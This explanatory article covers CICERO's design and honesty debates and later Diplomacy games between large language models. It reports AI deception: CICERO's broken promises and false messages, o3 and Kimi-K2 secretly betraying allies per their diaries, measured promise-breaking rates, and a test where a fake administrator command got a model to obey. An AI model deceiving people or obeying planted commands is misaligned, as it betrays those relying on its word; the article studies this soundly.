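# Andrew Goff, CICERO and the later games of Diplomacy between large language models

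## What is Diplomacy, and how was CICERO built to play it?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command a European power from 1901 onwards. It has no dice. Before each move, the players talk to one another in private, then write down orders that all take effect at the same time. Promises made in these talks are not binding. AI researchers have used the game as a test for several decades because a program needs allies as well as good moves to do well.

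Andrew Goff, an Australian, won the World Diplomacy Championship in 2009, 2011 and 2018, and discussed the 2018 win with the podcaster Amby in *Interview with Andrew Goff*. He is also a co-author of CICERO, a Diplomacy-playing program that Meta announced in November 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) credits him and two other tournament players with "Diplomacy expertise and data annotation"; other members of the team developed the algorithms. Since 2025, general-purpose language models that were not trained specially for Diplomacy have also played it against each other, and some of them lied to their allies. Diplomacy players have long debated whether lying is a good way to play.

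### Supply centres, support and the stab

The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres. Players may have one unit (an army or a fleet) for each centre they hold, so a captured centre makes one player stronger and another weaker. Each game year has a spring and an autumn turn, in which the players negotiate and move, and a winter turn, in which they add or remove units to match their centres. A player who holds 18 centres, a majority, wins outright, which players call a solo win. According to Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, most games end without one, usually in an agreed draw or on a date fixed beforehand. A scoring rule then divides the points.

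All units are equally strong, so an army that tries to enter a region where another army stands will fail. If two armies head for the same empty region, neither gets in. A unit can give up its own move to support another unit's, even one belonging to a different player, and the side with more support prevails. Suppose Austria wants to move an army from Vienna into Bohemia, where a German army stands. The move fails on its own, but if the Italian army in neighboring Tyrolia supports it, Austria has two units against one and the German army must leave.

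Now suppose that Austria, trusting Italy, has left the supply centre of Trieste empty. Austria has to write its orders before it can see Italy's. If the army in Tyrolia marches into Trieste instead of giving the promised support, the attack on Bohemia fails and Austria may lose a centre as well. Players call this a stab. It also has a downside for Italy, because Austria has little reason to cooperate with it again and the other five players have all seen the move. Players often lie in casual games, but honesty is "much more common and much more useful" at a high level, according to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*.

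Full-press Diplomacy is the version in which players negotiate freely. In no-press Diplomacy they cannot communicate, and programs had reached expert level at it by 2022. Full-press was harder because players depend on allies, and a program that learns only by playing against itself can settle into habits that no human partner would understand. This problem does not arise in chess or Go. A chess program can learn from millions of games against itself because a sufficiently good strategy in a two-player game works against anybody. Bakhtin and colleagues had seen the problem even in no-press Diplomacy, where an algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly in games with several humans.

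### A dialogue model that writes from a plan

CICERO has two main parts, a dialogue model that writes messages and a planner that chooses moves. The planner controls the dialogue model.

The team built the dialogue model by taking a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, already trained on text from the internet, and training it further on 40,408 games from webDiplomacy.net. These games contained about 12.9 million messages between human players. The model learnt to write the sort of message a person would send next, given the board, the recent moves and the conversation so far.

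A program that only imitates human players is easily deceived. Meta AI (2022) gives the example of an opponent who writes that he is glad the program agreed to move a unit out of Paris, when it had not. In the training games such messages nearly always follow a real agreement, so the program may leave Paris. Brown and colleagues measured the effect in one position. An imitation model playing England assigned a probability of about 94% to shipping an army to Norway, a natural move. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, the model assigned 85% to Belgium.

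The team therefore made the dialogue model base its messages on an intent, meaning the moves currently planned for CICERO and for the player it is addressing. If the intent has CICERO moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, CICERO might ask for that support.

To train a model in this way, the team had to label millions of human messages with the intent behind each. What the two players did next was an unreliable label, because people lie and change their minds. So the team trained a separate labelling model on turns that looked truthful. To select these, they estimated how likely each turn was to be followed on the next by a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% with the highest scores. On a small test set, the finished labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, against 77% for a simpler method. The dialogue model therefore learnt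 from examples in which messages and plans mostly agreed. Two expert players from the team judged its unfiltered messages in 126 positions and found 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 83% without intents.

### The planning rule

The planner predicts what the other six players will do and then looks for a good reply. For each player, it starts with a model of human play that estimates how likely a person is to choose each possible set of orders, given the board and the conversation. It then adjusts this prediction for the player's self-interest, using a second model that estimates a position's value as an expected share of the final score, between 0 and 1. The second model learnt from self-play without dialogue. During self-play, the team kept the program close to human habits to avoid the private conventions described above.

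The correction comes from an algorithm called piKL, and its core is one line:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here *a* is an action, meaning a possible set of orders for one player. τ(*a*) is its probability under human-like play, Q(*a*) is its average value against the moves predicted for the other players, and π(*a*) is its corrected probability. The sign ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The number λ sets the balance between human-like play and value. When λ is large, the exponential hardly varies between actions and the prediction stays near human-like play, while a small λ makes the most valuable action dominate. Brown and colleagues interpret λ as the gain in value that multiplies the odds of the better action by *e*, about 2.7.

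CICERO cannot know in advance whether an opponent plays by habit or by ruthless calculation, so the planner draws λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, and scales them up where the position is hard to evaluate. It runs 256 rounds of the calculation for CICERO and one other player, keeping a running average of the results, then repeats this for the next player. It works in pairs because the talks are private. If Italy and Austria have discussed a move on Venice, France should not be able to react to it.

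This procedure accounts for promises without a lie detector. A promise raises the probability of the promised move through τ, because people who promise a move often make it. If that move would be bad for the player who promised it, Q lowers its predicted probability.

CICERO chooses its own move by a different rule. It takes the single action with the highest total of value plus λ times the logarithm of τ, with λ fixed at 0.003, rather than drawing a move at random from the corrected probabilities. This matters for the question of honesty because, with λ that small, consistency with what CICERO has said does little more than break ties between moves of nearly equal value.

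### From the intent to the message, and back again

The move chosen this way becomes CICERO's half of the intent. For the other half, the planner picks the orders best for CICERO from those the recipient might plausibly give. The dialogue model then turns the pair into a message. The results could read much like ordinary bargaining. In a game reproduced in Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero*, CICERO, playing Germany, asked France to give back Munich and leave Holland alone. France wanted Liverpool and London in exchange, and CICERO agreed.

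The team could have given the dialogue model a false plan, but they gave it the planner's real one, which Bakhtin and colleagues say "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* calls the program honest in the sense that the dialogue model always tries to communicate the actual plan. The drawback is that the program may tell its victim where it is going to attack.

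Filters dealt with that problem and several others. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and together rejected about 53% of the candidate messages in the live games. A further check discarded messages that made CICERO's intended move seem less likely. On a test set, it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan and wrongly discarded 24% of the others. Another filter estimated how the recipient would react to each of eight candidate messages. When the expected outcomes for CICERO differed enough, it dropped the three worst messages. These would tend to include any that revealed a coming attack, so CICERO could keep quiet about a stab without writing anything false.

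The planner ran again after every message sent or received, and when negotiation time ended, CICERO played its latest plan. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which CICERO, as France, has just offered England a truce. If England accepts and offers to withdraw, the planner predicts an 85% chance that it will, and CICERO pulls its own fleet back. If England replies that it cannot trust France, the planner predicts about a 90% chance of an English attack, and CICERO uses the same fleet to attack Edinburgh. If England agrees but also asks France to move two armies away from the coast, CICERO withdraws the fleet and keeps the armies where they are.

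A small calculation with invented numbers shows how replanning can lead a player to break a promise. A player has promised a neighbour peace and can keep the promise or stab. Under human-like play, the probability of keeping it is 0.7 and that of stabbing is 0.3. Each move has a value of 0.30, and λ is 0.1. Because the values are equal, the exponentials cancel, and under the planning rule the player keeps the promise about 70% of the time. Then a third player mentions that the neighbour's best centre will be unguarded, and the value of the stab rises to 0.40. Its weight grows by a factor of exp(0.10/0.1), or 2.72, from 0.3 to about 0.82. The weight of keeping the promise is still 0.7, so the stab is now more likely, at about 54%.

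That is the planner's prediction for another player. When CICERO itself is the player, it keeps the promise every time if the two moves are worth the same, because the tie-breaker favours the promise, and it stabs every time if the stab is worth 0.40. With these probabilities, CICERO would switch for a much smaller gain of about 0.0025, on a scale where the average player scores 0.143.

So CICERO can tell a neighbour that it will keep the peace, which is its plan at the time, and attack the same neighbour a few minutes later. Nothing in the design requires CICERO to correct the message, and a correction would be the sort of leak that the last filter was meant to catch. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn and did not model its effect on relationships over a whole game, so the planner did not consider how a broken promise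 would affect later talks. Goff nevertheless counts honesty among the program's strengths in a video that Meta AI published with the launch.

### The 2022 test

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, the team entered CICERO in 40 games of a league on webDiplomacy.net, against 82 human players. The players were anonymous to one another, and nobody told them until the research was over that one of their opponents was a program. CICERO sent 5,277 messages, roughly 130 a game. One player voiced a suspicion that an opponent was a program in a chat after a game, but the suspicion did not spread.

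This was a "blitz" league. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game took less than two hours. Play stopped at the end of 1908, after eight game years. A solo win took all the points. Otherwise, each player's share was proportional to the square of their number of supply centres, which rewarded getting well ahead even without a solo win. For example, if a game ended with five surviving players on 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, the squares would add up to 250. The leader's square would be 100, earning 40% of the points for 29% of the centres.

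CICERO averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal split would give each player 14.3%. CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five, behind a player who averaged 35% over eleven games. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held within the league.

The result is strong for play at that speed. It is weaker evidence about slower games, where people negotiate in more detail and have time to notice a contradiction. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped CICERO's mistakes go unnoticed. CICERO also cooperated less successfully than the humans in its games. Brown and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. This happened 2.6 times a game for CICERO, up from 2.1 for the orders it had planned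 before any talking, and 3.5 times for the humans.

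## What has Goff said about AI players, and has he commented on the later games?

Goff's known remarks on AI players are about CICERO and date from 2022 and 2023. As of 5 December 2026, he is not known to have commented publicly on AI Diplomacy or any similar contest. In AI Diplomacy, according to Every, a large language model plays each of the seven powers.

Goff is still active in Diplomacy. At the 2026 world championship in Athens, he read out the orders at the deciding game so that spectators could follow it, and he presented Melbourne's successful bid to host the event in 2028. This comes from a June 2026 entry in Ivy.fm's podcast index, *Podcast appearances and mentions of andrew goff*. The entry's long episode notes include nothing about games between language models. The index has only one other entry since AI Diplomacy began in June 2025, an interview about inclusive schooling with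 an educator of the same name. A podcast index would miss remarks on a forum or in a livestream, so Goff may have commented on the later games elsewhere, and the lack of a comment in the index doesn't show what he thinks of them.

### What Goff said about CICERO

Goff thought that lying was usually counterproductive before he worked on CICERO, but his remarks at the launch in November 2022 were mostly about the program's temperament. He called it "ruthless", "resilient" and "patient", according to a summary that Ivy.fm reproduces, and found its direct way of talking "surprisingly human". Screenshot Media's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans at a classic board game* quotes him as saying that many people soften their approach or start "getting motivated by revenge", and that CICERO "never does that". This is compatible with his praise for its honesty, because a player can take every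 available centre without lying about it.

CICERO had nevertheless told people things that turned out to be untrue. In the Meta team's question-and-answer session on Reddit, Goff said that CICERO "lied" only by accident, because its messages matched its plan when it sent them and it later changed the plan.

Goff also told Vice in early 2023 that the human games used for training were full of lies, which the language model had to overcome to "get good". He said CICERO "performs better when it doesn't lie" and had learnt what the best human players learn, that "lies are a poor strategy". In fact, the team built the honesty in by tying the dialogue model to the planner's real moves, so CICERO did not learn it by lying and losing games. Honesty may still have improved its results, but Goff gave Vice no figures.

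Goff did explain why honesty might help. As the team made CICERO more truthful, it became more likely to tell players that it was about to attack them. Goff said that "it didn't matter" and that performance was better even when CICERO announced its attacks. He also announces attacks in his own games. He argued that a player who admits to an attack is easier to believe when he says he will not attack.

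To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Italy attacks Austria on 30% of turns and always denies it beforehand. After a denial, Austria still faces a 30% risk. If Italy instead admits four out of five attacks beforehand, it issues denials on 76% of turns, made up of the 70% when it keeps the peace and the 6% when it attacks without admitting it. The risk after a denial is then 6/76, or about 8%. Austria may now feel safe enough to send its armies elsewhere, which helps Italy whether it wants an ally or plans to attack a less defended Austria later.

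Announcing an attack obviously warns the victim. Goff answered that people don't trust what an attacker tells them about its moves. They assume a lie, then suspect that the attacker is tricking them with the truth, then suspect a double bluff, and end up where they started. That seems plausible early in a game. But an opponent who has seen several such announcements come true has good reason to believe the next one and defend against it, so the reputation that makes Italy's denials useful should also make its warnings riskier.

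In a 2023 interview with Wired, Goff summed up his view as "game theory says, 'Don't lie'". This is too strong as a general statement about game theory. Bluffing is part of good poker, for example, and the poker program Pluribus bluffed human players into folding. His claim is more reasonable for games like Diplomacy, where the same people have to keep dealing with one another. He also told Wired that CICERO "does stab, just rarely".

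### Kostick's objection

In the same article, the writer and Diplomacy player Conor Kostick objected that stabbing is essential to the game, and that CICERO had played a version in which it didn't have to lie.

Goff's remark about rare stabs answers the first part of this, at least in principle, because stabbing and lying are different acts. A player can attack an ally after saying nothing about the coming turn, or after announcing the attack, as Goff says he often does himself. So even if Kostick is right that a good player must sometimes turn on an ally, it doesn't follow that the player must lie to that ally first.

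The evidence on his second point, about the conditions of the 2022 test, is mixed. The games had a fixed end date and gave points for more than solo wins, so a player could do well without the late betrayal that a solo win often needs. The short negotiations also left little room for elaborate deceptions. But lying was also less risky in this league, because players were anonymous, so a liar's reputation did not follow them into the next game, and opponents had little time to compare stories. It is hard to tell which effect was larger without a comparable set of slow games.

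Many strong players agree with Goff on this. *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator* (Carter, 2026) describes a belief in the professional scene that elite players can win without lying. Goff was a member of the CICERO team, so his account of CICERO's honesty needs checking against the messages it sent.

### Promises that CICERO broke

"Lying" here can mean sending a false message, breaking a sincere promise after a change of plan, or sending an entirely true message that leaves out the one fact the recipient needed. On Reddit, Goff admitted that CICERO broke promises but denied that its messages were false when it sent them.

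Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that CICERO was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, went further and wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab". *We Need to Talk About Cicero* interprets this as implying that CICERO could not deliberately deceive.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *AI Deception*, a survey which the journal *Patterns* published in 2024. They define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which does not require a program to have beliefs or intentions. They went through transcripts of CICERO's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar".

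Some of Park and colleagues' examples are broken promises. Playing France, CICERO agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to make its gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. Goff's explanation fits both cases, since CICERO could have planned to keep each agreement when it made it. Park and colleagues reply that a player who commits honestly must mean the commitment at the time and also uphold it later.

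Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure how often this happened. They ran 24 new games in which humans filled 69 places, two to four per game, and CICERO filled the other 99. The humans played for over 200 hours in total. They had ten minutes to negotiate each turn and knew beforehand that they would face a program. Before each round of talks, they entered their planned moves. They also marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a suspected lie.

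Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a parser to find broken promises by turning each English message into a list of the moves it commits the sender to. They counted a commitment as broken if the sender's final orders left out a promised move. By this measure, CICERO broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to humans, while the humans broke one in 1.5% of their messages to one another and 1.2% of their messages to CICERO.

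So CICERO appears to have been about twice as reliable per message as the people it played. But it sent about 205 messages a game, against 107 for a human, and many of them contained no promise. It broke about 1.3 commitments a game, against 1.4 for a human. The parser was also unreliable, since only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real and it missed 29% of the real ones. The safest reading is that CICERO broke specific promises about moves roughly as often as people did, or somewhat less often.

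Wongkamjan and colleagues count such cases as deception even when the sender did not intend to deceive. In their example, Germany promises England that it will move to Sweden, then has to defend Denmark against France and does not tell England. Germany has not lied, but England may have given up its own move to support an army that never arrives.

### Messages that were false when CICERO sent them

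Park and colleagues' most damaging example comes from the same game as the demilitarised zone. CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England if another power moved in there. When England seemed convinced, CICERO told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of plan cannot explain it, because CICERO made its promise to England after arranging the attack.

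The order of the messages is strong but not conclusive evidence against Goff's account. CICERO replanned after every message, so it could have dropped the attack while writing to England and returned to it a little later. Alternatively, the dialogue model may have promised to help if somebody invaded because people in England's and France's positions often write such things. The intent behind a message consisted of planned moves, and such a promise is not a move, so there may have been no plan either to keep it or to break it. One could tell which of these happened from a log of the planner's choices at each message, but Park and colleagues based their case on the transcripts.

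CICERO's servers once failed for ten minutes during a game. When CICERO came back, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. No log is needed to tell that this was already false when CICERO sent it, rather than made false by a later change of plan. The dialogue model had learnt to write what a person would write, and a person might well have offered that excuse. The planner did not choose the message, because it dealt only with orders for armies and fleets.

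CICERO probably also sent a few false messages about its moves. In Meta's own tests, a small share of the dialogue model's drafts contradicted the current plan, and the filter for such messages missed some of them. "By accident" is a fair description of these messages too, but they differ from the accidents Goff described because the dialogue model had misstated a plan that had not changed.

Wongkamjan and colleagues' games cannot show how often this happened, because the humans could mark their own lies but CICERO could not. Humans suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO and in 7.1% of those from other humans. These suspicions are weak evidence that CICERO lied more, because the players were not good at spotting lies. Of the 162 messages between humans that the recipient suspected, the sender had marked only five as lies. The players also knew that a program was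 in the game and could usually work out which powers it controlled, which may have made them more suspicious of it.

The humans lied more to CICERO than to one another. They marked as lies 273 of their messages to CICERO (about 5.3%) and 45 of their messages to other humans (about 2.0%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to CICERO because they believed it would not hold a grudge. This fits Goff's reasoning about honesty. If the main reason not to lie is that the victim will remember it, people should lie more to a player who seems to forget.

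These figures also show that the broken-commitment count is a poor measure of lying. The humans marked 318 of their own messages as lies, but the parser found only 98 broken commitments among them. Many lies in Diplomacy are about other players or the firmness of an alliance and never mention a move. CICERO could tell lies like these and still have a low score for broken commitments.

### What CICERO left out

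Goff acknowledged to Vice that CICERO did not volunteer information "without intent", but said that if a player asked it a specific question, "it would usually give an honest answer". He said it had learnt this on its own. But the filter that dropped messages likely to hurt its position must have helped.

Keeping quiet about an attack can mislead just as effectively as a lie when the two players have an agreement and the victim is relying on it, though most people would not call it lying. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top players deliberately deceive others without saying anything untrue. The honesty that Goff recommends to human players therefore leaves plenty of room for deception.

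Nobody has measured how often CICERO misled people in this way. Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, calls the amount of deception by an AI model an "important and difficult question" in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He and his colleagues counted broken promises about moves and left the wider question for later, because answering it would require knowing what the recipient believed before and after each message.

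### Did honesty help CICERO win?

Goff's claim that CICERO played better when it did not lie is separate from the question of how honest it was. The game with the North Sea promise seems to count against his claim. CICERO won it with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, and Park and colleagues say its repeated deception helped. A single game cannot show that, since CICERO might have won by as much without deceiving England.

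Wongkamjan and colleagues' results raise a more general doubt about whether CICERO's messages had much to do with its success. CICERO won 20 of the 24 games against humans, yet it was not very persuasive. The researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful when a player dropped a planned move and made one that somebody else had suggested. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, and CICERO in 10.9% of its attempts.

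They also ran 180 games in which copies of CICERO played one another, with three copies able to send messages and four not. Some of the copies that could send messages used ordinary language, some could write only about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

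Talk may matter more in games with humans, who can take offence or become loyal in ways that copies of CICERO cannot. But if sensible messages gave CICERO so little advantage over random ones, its victories are weak evidence that honesty is a good strategy. Its skill at choosing moves could have been enough to win most of those games.

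## What did general-purpose language models do when they played each other?

AI Diplomacy began at Every, a technology publication that also runs a consulting business. Alex Duffy, then Every's head of AI training, built the project with the developer Tyler Marques. They launched it on 5 June 2025 as open-source software, with a live stream of the games. Duffy wanted to know which models he could trust and which would win under pressure. Some models broke agreements, and Duffy says that some wrote in a private diary beforehand that they planned to do so. The most striking examples come from his and Every's accounts. A later paper by his team measured broken promises more systematically, but for only four models.

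### How a language model plays Diplomacy

The launch featured 18 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. Seven played in each game. In each negotiation phase, a model could send up to five messages, to one player or to everyone.

The models relied on a harness, the software that describes the game to them, passes on their messages and turns their replies into legal moves. The first version gave them long tables of every territory, unit and possible move. In *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025), Duffy recalls that games froze and the models made random, often illegal moves. His collaborator Sam Paech asked whether a person could play from that information, and clearly no one could. The team replaced the tables with plain-text summaries of who held what, which regions were connected and which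 moves mattered.

The harness also gives each model a private diary, a list of goals and a label for every rival, from enemy (−2) to ally (2). *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the prompt used to update them. The model must summarise the negotiations, list the moves it has agreed to, and state "whether you intend to fulfil them". It has this summary when it writes its orders.

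In AI Diplomacy, the same model writes the messages, the diary and the orders, whereas CICERO had a separate planner. Nothing in the harness forces the three to be consistent. Duffy says in the interview *We Taught AI to Play Games* that a developer could change this by telling the models never to lie, or by adding a classifier that checks their orders against what they said in negotiations.

The diaries make lies easier to identify than they were in CICERO's games, where outside critics had only the transcripts. If a model promises support but writes in its diary that it will attack instead, the promise was probably a lie, though the model may have made it sincerely and decided to break it only when writing the entry. A diary is also text that the model produces on request, and it may not reflect what determines the orders. Duffy acknowledges that researchers are still working out how much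 they can rely on such private reasoning.

### The launch games

o3 was the most successful model. Duffy says it built coalitions, schemed against other players and cut down anyone who was getting too strong. He names o3 and Llama 4 as some of the biggest schemers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also won, but mainly because it understood its options and carried out its moves well.

R1 was more theatrical. It opened one game with the threat "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight", and its personality changed with the country it played. It nearly won more than once and cost about a hundredth as much as o3. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, playing England, wrote 300-word messages and was eliminated early.

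The Claude models won no games. Dan Shipper of Every suggested to Duffy that Claude kept losing because it was "too honest". Duffy agreed, but he went on to describe a different problem, which was that Claude kept pushing for a draw after the team had explicitly told it that a draw was impossible.

It is not clear how many games these descriptions are based on. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), which retells Duffy's launch article, counts 15 runs, with o3 the overwhelming winner and one win for Gemini. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025) mentions dozens of games that lasted up to 36 hours each. Fifteen games would provide 105 places for 18 models, or about six games per model. A model of average strength, which wins one game in seven, would win none of its six games about 40% of the time. The chance that three such models would all win nothing is roughly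 7%. Claude's record therefore suggests a real weakness, but it is weak evidence about any one version of Claude.

The organisers also chose which episodes to publicise. Every's headline summary was that the best models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". "Learned" is misleading, because the team did not train the models on their games.

### Two betrayals

In the most elaborate deception that Every describes, o3 played Italy and Gemini 2.5 Pro played Germany. For more than 40 game years, o3 told Germany they were allies while secretly working to defeat it. Every also describes o3 leading a coalition to stop Gemini from winning, while secretly protecting Germany from elimination. o3 then took the victory itself. Keeping Germany alive presumably helped o3 because the other players still had a reason to fight Germany instead.

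According to Firstpost, o3 wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". The note is stronger evidence of deception than a broken promise, because it rules out an innocent change of plan. Firstpost also reports that o3 won over Claude, initially Gemini's ally, by offering a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. o3 then eliminated Claude and won the game. Firstpost describes the diary note and the draw offer as separate events, so they may come from different games.

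Duffy and colleagues document another betrayal in more detail. Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played France, and Devstral-Small, a much smaller model from the French company Mistral, played Italy. In autumn 1906, France demanded that Italy withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice or face "war with a French boot on your throat". In return, France offered to move its own army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps.

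Italy did everything France asked, but France's half of the bargain threatened Italy, because Tuscany borders Rome, one of Italy's supply centres. In spring 1908, three rounds of moves later, Kimi-K2 decided to send the army in Tuscany into Rome. It wrote in its diary that the move "disrupts Italy's southern holdings and prepares for further expansion", and that a nearby fleet could support it.

The diary shows that the attack was deliberate, but the published extract does not cover the earlier offer, so it is unclear what Kimi-K2 was planning in 1906. The model may have intended the army in Tuscany for an invasion from the start, or it may have seen the opportunity later. It is also unclear whether CICERO planned to break its promises when it made them.

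Kimi-K2 behaved very differently as Turkey in a game where o3 played Russia. In autumn 1903, o3 demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although it could have defended itself, and on the next turn o3 took Constantinople and moved against Ankara. By autumn 1905, Turkey was nearly eliminated. o3 offered Kimi-K2 an "honourable exit" if it disbanded its last fleet, and promised not to pester it in future games. Kimi-K2 accepted and passed on information about Italy's plans.

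Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 dominates weaker models and submits to stronger ones. The two games can't establish that, because Kimi-K2 was also in a much better position as France than as Turkey. A fairer test would give it the same position against both opponents.

### Measuring how well the models played

For a more controlled comparison, Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small. The games had three rounds of negotiation per turn and ended in 1925 at the latest. The paper gives the number of models as 13 in one place and 16 in another, and its table of scores lists 12. The score is:

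Score = years survived + supply centres + (for a winner) years left before 1925

The published scores imply that the years count from 1900. A model that survives to 1925 with 12 centres scores 25 + 12 = 37. A winner counts as having survived to the end, so a model that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

o3 came first with an average of 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. Google's small Gemma 3 model came last with 29.4. The margins of error for the leading models were about three points, so the order at the top could easily be due to chance. The game engine also rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid.

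o3 stayed on better terms with the other players than Kimi-K2 did, even when it had a large military. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether these good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies, so they ran the same test without negotiation. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1 points, which probably was not. This is consistent with their idea, but they do not report a test of whether the lead really grew. o3 may also simply be better at choosing moves, with negotiation adding enough noise to hide it.

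### How often they broke promises

The team measured promise-keeping for four models, over eight games each, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o first picked out the promises in France's messages, including conditional offers and suggestions that began with "Let's" or "We should". If there were several possible promises, the team kept the one the judge was most confident about. A second copy of GPT-4o then compared that promise with France's next set of orders. It counted the promise as broken if France attacked after promising not to, helped somebody else attack, or failed to give support it had promised.

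By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. The rates varied greatly with the type of promise:

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
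| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how much each promise limits their strategy, and break the most limiting ones. But incompetence would produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires it to remember the agreement and write exactly the right order. Many of these models were bad at that, and even among the top models, only about half of the orders to support another unit's move succeeded.

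The first two columns are therefore better evidence of betrayal, because breaking a promise to leave somebody alone usually requires attacking them. Kimi-K2 broke such promises much more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made more promises of joint attacks, which all four models usually broke, but that explains little of the gap between the two models' overall rates of broken promises. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and broken each type at the rate it actually did, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

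The judge looked at messages and orders but not at the diaries, so these figures do not distinguish lies from sincere promises that the model later dropped or failed to carry out. The judge also checked only the next set of orders. Kimi-K2's attack on Italy came three rounds of moves after the agreement, so the method would not have counted it as a breach of that agreement.

The judge's accuracy is uncertain too. The team had three versions of GPT-4o, differing only in a randomness setting, label the same 50 messages. The versions agreed 84% of the time, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance. This shows that GPT-4o is fairly consistent with itself, but not that a human Diplomacy player would agree with it.

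The figures also cannot be compared with CICERO's much lower rate of broken commitments, because that rate is a share of all its messages rather than of its promises.

### Whether lying persuaded other models

The team also tested whether a lie could win over a hostile player. Their method, Critical State Analysis, replays one moment of a game many times with a single change. It needs about one eightieth of the text processing of full games, so the team could run many more trials.

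In this experiment, all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy. The team told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships using reason, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a "jailbreak". The jailbreak was a fake administrator's command that ordered the recipient to obey. Gemini 2.5 Pro, R1 and GPT-4.1-mini each played Turkey in 20 trials per method, and Mistral-Small always played the other powers. An attempt counted as a success if a recipient changed its label for Turkey from "enemy" to anything better.

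The fake command succeeded 31% of the time and lying 11%. Lying and apologising worked much better than reason, empathy or fairness. GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success with anything except the fake command.

It is hard to draw conclusions about Diplomacy from this experiment. Mistral-Small was the only target, and a player that gives Turkey a better label may still attack it. Each trial also ended after one round of talks, so no liar had to deal with a victim who had discovered the lie. The experiment does show that a small model may obey a fake command from another player, but such a command would be a poor way to fool an experienced human.

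### How much the prompts mattered

The models' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions. With the basic prompts, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold, or stay where they were, 58.9% of the time, wasting turns it could have used to expand. The team rewrote the prompts in three steps, in the last version telling the model that holding meant a "0% WIN RATE" and calling its units "conquistadors, not castle guards". Holding fell to 24.1% of orders. With these prompts, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three out of ten.

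In August 2025, Duffy described similar tests of newer models in *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*. The models played France in 20 games against weaker opponents. GPT-5 did badly with the basic prompts but became "a formidable contender" with the aggressive ones. Duffy later said it had improved more than any other model. o3 still led overall, but Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the basic prompts.

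That result is surprising, because the Claude models had won no games at the launch. The difference may be due to the opponents. In June, they faced o3 and other strong players that could exploit their tendency to seek a draw, while in August Claude Sonnet 4 played much weaker models. Its failure in the first games therefore did not reflect a general inability to play Diplomacy.

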